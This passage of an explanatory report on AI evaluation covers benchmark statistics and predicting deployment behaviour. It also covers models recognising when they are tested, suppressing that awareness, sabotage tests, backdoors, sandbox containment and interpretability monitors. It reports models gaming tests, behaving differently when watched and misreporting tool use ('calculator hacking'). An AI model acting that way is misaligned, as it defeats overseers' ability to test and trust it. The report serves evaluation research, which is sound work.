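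Suppose now that the evaluator has chosen her bugs at random and graded them perfectly. Luck in the choice of bugs still affects the score. Each bug counts as 1 if the system repairs it and 0 if it does not. If the true rate of repair is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and its square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically falls from the true rate:

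standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or about 9 points either way. A score of 70 out of 100 is therefore evidence for a rate between 61% and 79%. The evaluator would need four times as many bugs to halve that margin.

Bugs are seldom independent, though. Suppose the hundred bugs come in twenty groups of five, each group from one part of the shop's software, and a system that can repair one bug in a group is likely to manage the others. Write m for the size of a group and r for the correlation between two results in it. The variance of a group's total is then larger than it would be for independent bugs by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, because every pair of results in the group tends to rise and fall together. The hundred bugs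 carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the effective sample size is about 33. The margin widens to about 16 points, so the true rate could be from 54% to 86%. If the results within each group were identical, the evaluator would in effect have tested 20 bugs. Adding new groups would help her more than adding bugs to existing groups.

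The network's three-way split also leaves fewer tasks for the final test. If the evaluator keeps 25 of her hundred bugs for it, the margin of error grows to 18 points even when all 25 are independent. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since a tester with thousands of tasks can use a smaller share for tuning. With only a hundred, using more tasks to get the best performance from the system makes the final measurement less precise.

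When she compares two systems, she can recover some precision by testing both on the same bugs. Suppose a new reviewer raises the score from 70 to 78. If the evaluator had tested each version on its own random hundred bugs, the margin on the difference would be about 12 points, too wide to rule out luck. With the same hundred bugs for both, only those on which the versions disagree affect the difference. If the new version repaired nine bugs that the old one missed, and missed one that the old one repaired, the margin would be about 6 points and the improvement would probably be real. If the versions disagreed on 40 bugs, with the new one ahead 24 to 16, the margin would again be about 12 points. She therefore needs the result for each bug as well as the two totals.

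A margin of error accounts only for the sources of error included in its calculation. With 600 independent questions, the top score of about 67% on DualChem would have a margin of under 4 points, but the calculation does not test whether the questions measure how much a novice would gain.

### Repeated runs and different harnesses

The same system can repair a bug on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the network notes that their outputs can vary even at the setting meant to remove the randomness, partly because of how a provider groups requests on its computers. The evaluator therefore has two sources of luck to account for, which bugs she picked and how each run went. If she runs each of n bugs k times, the squared standard error is

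B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the variance between bugs in the system's chance of repairing them, and W is the average variance between runs on the same bug. For a 70% score the two add up to 0.21, but the split can differ a great deal. The table gives the 95% margins for the two extremes.

| Behaviour of the system | Bugs like these, one run each | Bugs like these, five runs each | These 100 bugs only, five runs each |
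|---|---|---|---|
| Always repairs 70 bugs, never the other 30 | 9 points | 9 points | 0 |
| Has a 70% chance on every bug | 9 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The last column shows a distinction that testers often leave unstated. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the February 2026 statistical guide AI 800-3, a single accuracy figure can measure either of two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because the test's questions are only a sample of that population. NIST tested 22 models on three common benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a model that beats another on a benchmark has not necessarily been shown to do better on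 similar questions.

To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST favours generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Because all the models' results help to estimate each question's difficulty, the margins of error are narrower than with a plain average. This gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check. The AI Security Institute's statistical work on long agent tasks uses a similar idea.

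The method also gives information about the questions. GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of difficult science questions whose writers labeled each one by difficulty. NIST found only a weak relationship between those labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. To get a more precise score, a tester would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and more from adding runs on the logic task.

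Repeated runs matter for the owner's decision as well as for the margin. If the system always fails on the same 30 bugs, and they all concern payments, he can send payment bugs to a programmer. If it fails on a different 30 each time, he can't tell in advance which bugs to send. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, and found that agents often got different results under identical conditions. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

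None of these runs measures how the score would change with a different harness. Suppose scores vary between reasonable harnesses with a standard deviation of 8 points. An evaluator who has used one harness but wants to describe the model in general should add that variance to the sampling variance. The standard error becomes √(4.6² + 8²), or about 9.2 points, and the margin doubles from 9 to 18. She cannot estimate the 8 points from her own data, however many bugs she runs, because measuring variation between harnesses requires at least two. The shop's owner will use only one harness, so it is part of the system he is buying, and he needs the extra term only if he changes it.

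Few evaluations account for all these errors in the final score. NIST's ARIA pilot combines several kinds of data into one assessment of an AI application. In its report on the pilot, NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the methods it is still developing.

### Would common standards help?

Common standards would help buyers, because an official who receives scores from two suppliers cannot compare them if one allowed five attempts and the other allowed one. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a platform on which US agencies can try out AI models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed to help the GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the two plan checklists for other agencies to adopt. Common standards would also help regulators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose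 AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but without shared methods each developer can decide for itself what that takes.

The objection is that a standard adopted too early would lock in poor tests. Once officials require a certain benchmark, developers have a reason to train for it, and a saturated or faulty test may stay in the rules for years after researchers have abandoned it. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, although Scale builds new tests and so has an interest in making that argument. More concretely, the Princeton comment argues that the draft of AI 800-2 treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, and that NIST should make reliability a goal of evaluation in its own right. If NIST finalised the guide unchanged and buyers copied it into their contracts, suppliers could meet the terms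 with an agent that is accurate on average but fails unpredictably.

In an undated draft on its measurement work, NIST doubts that one meaningful metric could cover all of AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead proposes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on testing, a proposal it will give to standards bodies, which will probably change it. Most of the guidance is unfinished, and all of it is voluntary.

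| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March; the international network still linked to this draft in July |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published in February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing a custom assessment (TEVV-Athlon) | First draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
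| NIST draft on uplift | How much AI helps a person do a task | Draft for comment, November 2026 |
| NIST zero draft on testing | General testing and evaluation | Outline |

The objection is strong against a compulsory list of benchmarks but much weaker against a common way of reporting results. A tester could change her tasks every month and still report the model's version, the provider, the harness, the number of attempts, how she checked the grader, and how her tasks are grouped. Another tester could then repeat the work or find mistakes in it. Reporting these details would not fix a bad test, and it would make testing more expensive. The network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, and whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. Its July guide also mostly excludes agents, because they raise further questions about harnesses,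 isolation and reliability, so it offers the least advice on systems like the shop's.

Keeping a test hidden protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test for wrong answers the way the Princeton researchers did with τ-bench. Reporting rules cannot resolve this conflict. NIST or another body could let independent reviewers read the hidden questions under a promise of confidentiality. Developers would have to trust those reviewers, who would need a way to report a faulty question without revealing the others.

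## Can a test predict how a system will behave in use?

The shop's owner wants to know how his system will handle next month's complaints. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts behaviour outside the test, and even a precise, repeatable score can lack it. In its challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA argues that today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents perform in the real world. These benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and a capable agent can game them if it learns it is being tested.

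DARPA wants testers to intervene by deliberately changing the conditions and observing the response. The shop's evaluator could let the system start on the discount bug and then take the payment service offline. If she ran each bug several times with the disruption and several times without it, starting from the same copy of the code, she could attribute any consistent difference to the disruption. This would show her something about how the system handles an outage, which she could not learn from an average score over a hundred undisrupted runs. *Propensity Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to misbehaviour. It varied features of a simulated workplace, such as whether anyone oversaw the model and whether the model faced replacement. Among other effects, it measured how each change altered the odds that Claude models would remark on being tested.

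DARPA also wants dynamic benchmarks, which testers renew faster than systems can learn them. Testing a model on new bugs every month would prevent it from memorising the answers, but July's score would then differ from June's partly because the bugs differ. The evaluator could reuse a few secret bugs each month to help compare the scores, but those bugs might leak. DARPA does not say how accurate a forecast has to be to count as a success.

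A test can mislead even if it is new and includes many disruptions. The test setting may differ from the one in which people use the system, the model may detect that it is being tested, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear.

### When the test differs from real use

The most direct way to check a forecast is to record it before a model's release and compare it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI researchers did this for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. They then had the unreleased model write the next reply and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving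 the user about tools. The share of bad replies was their forecast, and after the release they used the same grader to measure the real rate.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where they could compare the two on misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The usual test did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

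Predicting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than a naive forecast of no change, but it was no better on average. It did better where rates had changed substantially, beating the naive forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

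To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from the period when it was itself in use. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated software and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. The harness can therefore distort forecasts as well as benchmark scores. With a perfect imitation of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

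OpenAI tested its own method on its own products, and the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders have no access to the conversations it used. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Tests using WildChat still predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so an outside tester could get a rough forecast from it. But no collection of old conversations covers new uses. If the shop starts selling to wholesalers, last year's complaints will be little help in predicting how the system handles bulk orders.

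### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could lead a model to behave well because someone is watching, behave badly because nothing in the test seems real, or hide a skill. Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 in a fresh conversation and asked whether each came from a test or real use. For every type of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution" often revealed that a transcript came from a test. The study's simulated conversations looked much more like real ones.

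Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, by reading its written reasoning, or by examining the numbers it computes. When they ask, they usually report a score called AUROC. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

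*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, including tests that developers now use before release. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

Li and colleagues also found biases in how researchers had measured awareness. Every model they tried as a judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so changing the mix of models that the real conversations come from can change which judge appears most aware. The wording of the question also affected scores. One fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests that it might be, so Li and colleagues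 treat the score as an upper limit on what the model would notice without being asked. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Reading a model's reasoning avoids planting the idea. The researcher simply counts how often the model remarks that it may be in a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of its runs in some scenarios. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point to the AI Security Institute's results for two successive Claude models:

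| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anyone who had looked only at the first row would have concluded that the problem was going away.

Internal measures of whether a model recognizes a test have so far disagreed with the other measures, though they might still settle the question. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in each of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies stated no awareness of being tested, and the prompts with the strongest signal were barely more likely than others to produce such a statement. The signal may reflect only a difference in wording between test prompts and ordinary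 ones, rather than any conclusion by the model about being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which they knew whether a model had classified a prompt as a test. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it had, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. The model used the sign on nearly every question in a quiz about common misconceptions but on only 5% of the harmful requests in one safety benchmark, so it was mostly reacting to exam-style questions. The researchers also checked whether several kinds of internal detector could predict the sign before it appeared. None could do so reliably, even though the exam-style cues were conspicuous.

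### How realistic can a test become?

The AI Security Institute has tried to build tests that models cannot distinguish from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working as a research assistant inside an AI company. To check its realism, the team collected records of its own staff using the real Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. It then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time on these everyday tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

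The models did much better when the team used the same software but gave the simulated assistant a chance to sabotage safety research. They often described the situation as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from an unconvincing environment, which better software can reduce, from awareness that comes from the task itself. The second kind may be unavoidable, because the tests concern high-stakes jobs that models probably do not yet do. It may also matter less, because the test would still represent real use fairly if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task there.

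Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested. A grading model flagged some cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. This is some evidence that the models do not tend to sabotage such research. As the team acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about a model that would do so only when confident it would not be caught.

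Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened models' internal signals of being tested. This changed how safely the models behaved, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added or deleted remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

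A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a model changed its behavior for the test, but it makes a good result hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model frequently mentioned that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

### Would it help to remove the awareness?

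Some proposals change the test rather than the model, for example by using real conversations or a more convincing harness. *Interpretability*, a list of research questions from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, suggests rewording a test question, while keeping its content, until it no longer triggers the model's internal signal of being tested. Li and colleagues more modestly propose that testers publish a recognition score next to each safety result, so that readers know how much to trust it.

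Other proposals change the model. In steering, researchers adjust the numbers a model computes while it runs. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised that it was being tested, then used steering to make it act during tests as it did with real users.

One objection to changing the model is that this may hide bad behaviour instead of correcting it. Donnelly and colleagues' results show how that could happen. On the quiz about misconceptions, the original model mentioned that it was answering a test question in 43% of cases and the retrained one in only 20%, yet the retrained model put its section sign in almost every answer. A developer who trained a model to stop mentioning tests could report a lower rate of awareness while the model still recognised them, and later testers would lose a useful warning.

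Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can also change its behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, small units within a model, whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. They held the activity of 5,000 of these neurons at its usual level for other text. The share of runs containing remarks about testing fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test.

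The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When the researchers left intact the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back. So if a tester suppresses a model's awareness of being tested and it starts helping with crimes, that may be how it treats real users, or the suppression may have damaged its ability to refuse.

The danger is greatest when a developer trains awareness of being tested out of a model and then releases it, because the change affects every later test. Steering a copy for a single test is safer, especially if the tester compares it with an equally large change to unrelated neurons, as Feng and colleagues did. Making the test more realistic avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged. None of these methods corrects bad behaviour, so if a model behaves worse when it detects no test, the developer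 still has to fix that and then check the fix with a test the model doesn't detect.

### When failures are too rare to see

Suppose the shop's evaluator is looking for a serious failure, such as an edit that exposes customers' card numbers. She runs n independent tests and sees none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with what she saw, she can ask at what rate a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

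(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 100 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would still be about 100 failures in a million uses. The real rate might be far lower, but the test alone can't establish that.

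The calculation is also fragile. A single failure in the 30,000 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles. If the evaluator made her 30,000 tests by rewording 300 bug reports, the results would be correlated, and the limit could be as high as 1%. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it is a poor guide to a model that recognised the test and behaves differently elsewhere.

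Developers with millions of users can also miss rare failures in testing. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. They suggest stratified sampling, in which testers examine more of the situations where failure is likely and then adjust the results for this oversampling.

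In the shop, suppose that 1% of edits touch the payment code and that 1% of those edits expose card numbers, while other edits never do. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 edits would include about 30 payment edits and probably no failures. If the evaluator tested 3,000 payment edits instead, she would expect about 30 failures. Multiplying that 1% failure rate by the 1% share of payment edits gives the correct overall rate. But she has to know the share and be right that other edits are safe. If layout edits could also expose card numbers, this test would miss those failures.

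Schmidt Sciences asks whether researchers can estimate the probability of failures that may never appear in a test. One approach is to extrapolate from the few inputs on which failure is most likely (the tail of the distribution). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers with access to those probabilities can multiply the ones for the tokens in a particular harmful edit to get the chance that the model would write it, even if it never does. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing the harmful edit when given a certain bug report, an ordinary test on that report would almost certainly show no failure, but researchers using this approach would count it as a near miss.

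Suppose the evaluator calculates this chance for many bug reports and finds the highest. It is 1 in a million among 100 reports, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000. The highest chance rises tenfold each time she collects ten times as many reports. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million reports will have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the harmful edit. She could not have made this estimate by counting failures among the 10,000 reports.

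The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, but the pattern must eventually break, because it would put the probability of failure at 100% for 100 million reports and above 100% for more. Future reports also have to resemble the ones she tested. A backdoor might produce no near misses until something triggers it, so it would not show up in the tail. There may also be thousands of ways to write the same harmful edit, in which case the probability of one version understates the total. Extrapolation is therefore much more useful for failures that become gradually more likely as inputs get worse than for failures with a hidden trigger.

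### Realistic tests need secure surroundings

A convincing test of the shop's system would include a working mail server and payment service. If the test used the shop's real ones, an agent that failed could email real customers or charge their cards. Williams and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for tests of agents. Testers often cannot recreate everything an agent might interact with, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the leaks and damage the test is meant to predict.

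One option is to use another language model to simulate the outside world. In the AI Security Institute's simulated research assistant, a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands. But Souly and colleagues found that, without detailed guidance, the second model could make the simulation unrealistic by inventing suspiciously convenient tools or returning obviously fake results.

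OpenAI's researchers improved on this by giving the simulating model more information, including the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of what real tools had returned. They then asked a judge model to pick the real continuation of a session from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. However, the judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots. The simulating model could also consult read-only versions of network services. Read-only access prevents changes to outside systems, but testers still have to secure the connection.

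The AI Security Institute also builds mock websites and networks for its tests of autonomous systems, and it plans larger ones that imitate company networks and industrial equipment. It would use these to measure how well an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack. Containing the agent is especially difficult in these tests, because the skills that help it pass could also help it escape.

DARPA has a separate challenge on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. It wants designers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy and to build sandboxes whose limits others can verify. The challenge mainly concerns agents in use, but testers need this protection earlier, when they know least about what a model can do and are trying hardest to draw out its abilities. They could have a red team attack the test environment before the model enters it, and keep real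 passwords and customer data out of it. But an agent that finds no internet connection, an empty mailbox and a list of invented customers has good evidence that it is being tested, so containment researchers also have to make sandboxes look like open environments.

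## How much can be learned by looking inside a model?

A safe model and one that behaves safely only because it recognises the test may act the same way during testing, but their internal activity may differ. If researchers could use that activity to detect that a model was lying, or to find the step at which it went wrong, they would depend less on observing the misbehaviour itself. But researchers have to work out what the numbers a model computes represent, and a plausible interpretation can still be wrong.

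### What the agendas want explained

DARPA wants operators to be able to predict a model's decisions from the mechanisms inside it, even under stress or when those mechanisms change during use. Many operators cannot see inside the models they use, so DARPA also wants ways to trace a failure late in a long run back to its cause without that access. Experts cannot analyse every new model by hand, so another challenge is to automate explanations for different users and for text, images and sound. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

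The remaining challenges concern agents and AI systems that do science. For agents, plans and memory need explaining as well as outputs. Once an AI system that does science knows more than the experts who check it, those experts need other grounds for believing its results. DARPA wants evidence outsiders can trace, such as code, proofs and experiments, and tests of whether any AI reviewers are reliable.

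In its list of questions for the Alignment Project, UK AISI first asks whether there is some mechanism that a model must use whenever it deceives. A detector for that mechanism might still work on far more capable models. UK AISI also asks whether lie detectors stop working when developers train models against them, and whether combining a detector with interrogation would catch more lies. Other questions concern "bad contexts", the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. If researchers could identify these from the model's internals, developers could train the model on them before a user or attacker found them.

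### Probes, features and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, h, which is a list of thousands of numbers.

A probe is a simple calculation that estimates one property from h. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the shop's reviewer registers that an edit deletes a safety check. She gives it 200 edits, half of which delete a check, and records h at one layer just before each verdict. She averages h over each half and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, w. For a new edit, she calculates

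probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A high score means the reviewer's activity resembles its activity on edits that delete a check. Probes take little compute, but each one is trained to detect only the property that the researcher chose and labelled, and it may instead detect a different property that happens to match the labels. UK AISI worries that a probe meant to detect what a model believes may instead detect what the model thinks the user believes.

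A sparse dictionary needs no labels. Its builders assume that h combines many more concepts than it has numbers, with only a few active at once. They train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each h from a long list of directions, which they call features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, and each a is how much of that feature is present. At any one token, nearly all the a values are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ). A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The researcher then looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and names it, for example "payment code".

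UK AISI notes that the penalty can make a feature miss some of what it should detect. Suppose one feature stands for payment code and another for refunds. Activating both on a refund edit adds to the penalty, so training may build the payment direction into the refund feature and leave the payment feature inactive. Anyone using the payment feature to flag changes to payment code would then miss edits to refunds.

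Neither method shows whether the model uses what the researcher has found. To find out, she has to change the model's internal activity. In activation patching, she runs the reviewer on an edit that deletes a check and on a matching edit that keeps it. She then repeats the first run but replaces one component's output with its output from the second run. If the verdict changes from rejection to approval, the component carried information that affected the verdict. Researchers can also remove a signal or add one to steer the model, although UK AISI says no such method has yet proved a reliable, central technique.

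### A signal that predicts the verdict without causing it

Suppose two signals inside the reviewer each take the value 0 or 1. Signal c is 1 when an edit deletes a safety check, and signal p is 1 when an edit touches the payment code. The reviewer calculates

s = 4c + 0p − 2

and rejects the edit with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the researcher's 200 edits, every deleted check happened to be in the payment code, and all the other edits were elsewhere. Both signals therefore predict the verdict equally well. She can separate them by taking an edit for which both are 1 and changing one at a time.

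| Change | c | p | s | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Switch off p | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Switch off c | 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

Only c affects the verdict. A monitor built on p would have worked perfectly on the 200 edits but failed on the first deleted check in the shipping code.

An intervention can also miss a cause. If the reviewer kept a second copy of c and used whichever copy was larger, switching off one copy would not change the verdict, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the signal did nothing. A separate problem is that a large intervention can put the model into a state that never arises in normal use.

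### The shared workspace study

The most ambitious recent study of this kind came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words but has not necessarily written. For each layer, they measured how a small change in h at one token would alter the last layer's activity at that token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

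J = average of ∂h_last(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by J, and then by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into token scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging matters because a concept can affect a particular sentence in ways that have little to do with the model's general tendency to name it.

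When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

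The activity that the lens can describe, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity. They define it as the activity that a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to. They then built probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 questions and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When they stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space indirectly, swapping it worked only 6% of the time.

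The study also found a readable signal that affects the model's output in some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model eight passages with different tasks, and replaced the signal for each passage's language with the signal for another language. When they swapped "French" in for a Spanish passage, the model said the text was French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and could still detect a French sentence among the Spanish ones. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so seeing it there would show that the information was present, but not whether the model was using it.

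The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked the model about the length or gave it a task that needed it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful behaviour might also become so routine that it bypasses the J-space. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect every dangerous plan.

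Other limits come from the lens's design. It has one direction per token, so it splits "prompt injection" into two separate words, and concepts with no short name may not appear. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists from later layers.

In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers another explanation for the swaps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, without first working out the country. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should take effect at the same depth in the model.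 In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept, such as the country, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the team's prompts.

The "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the model but also large differences, including its lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer with a small reproduction on an open model, concludes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The answer doesn't affect whether the lens helps explain a model's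 mistakes.

### Do the complicated tools beat simple ones?

A probe that detects 95% of deleted safety checks is no achievement if a text search for the deleted lines detects as many. Researchers therefore need to compare interpretability tools with simpler methods, including reading what the model wrote.

The logit lens is a simpler alternative to the Jacobian lens that needs less compute. It leaves out J and applies the model's output matrix directly to an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed much of the same structure, but less reliably, and that the two lenses agreed closely in the last few layers. According to Nanda, a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain came from including later tokens. The Jacobian lens needs little extra compute, however. Nanda found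 that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to build a working lens, whereas training a sparse dictionary takes a lot of compute.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave different tools to an AI agent that investigated odd behaviour in models. According to Nanda's summary, the lens was moderately better than sparse features in some settings and about as good as a more resource-intensive method that describes activity in sentences. It was much worse at explaining why a model switched languages or exploited flaws in its training rewards. Nanda considers the comparison noisy because the sentence-writing method, which makes errors itself, helped supply the answers treated as correct.

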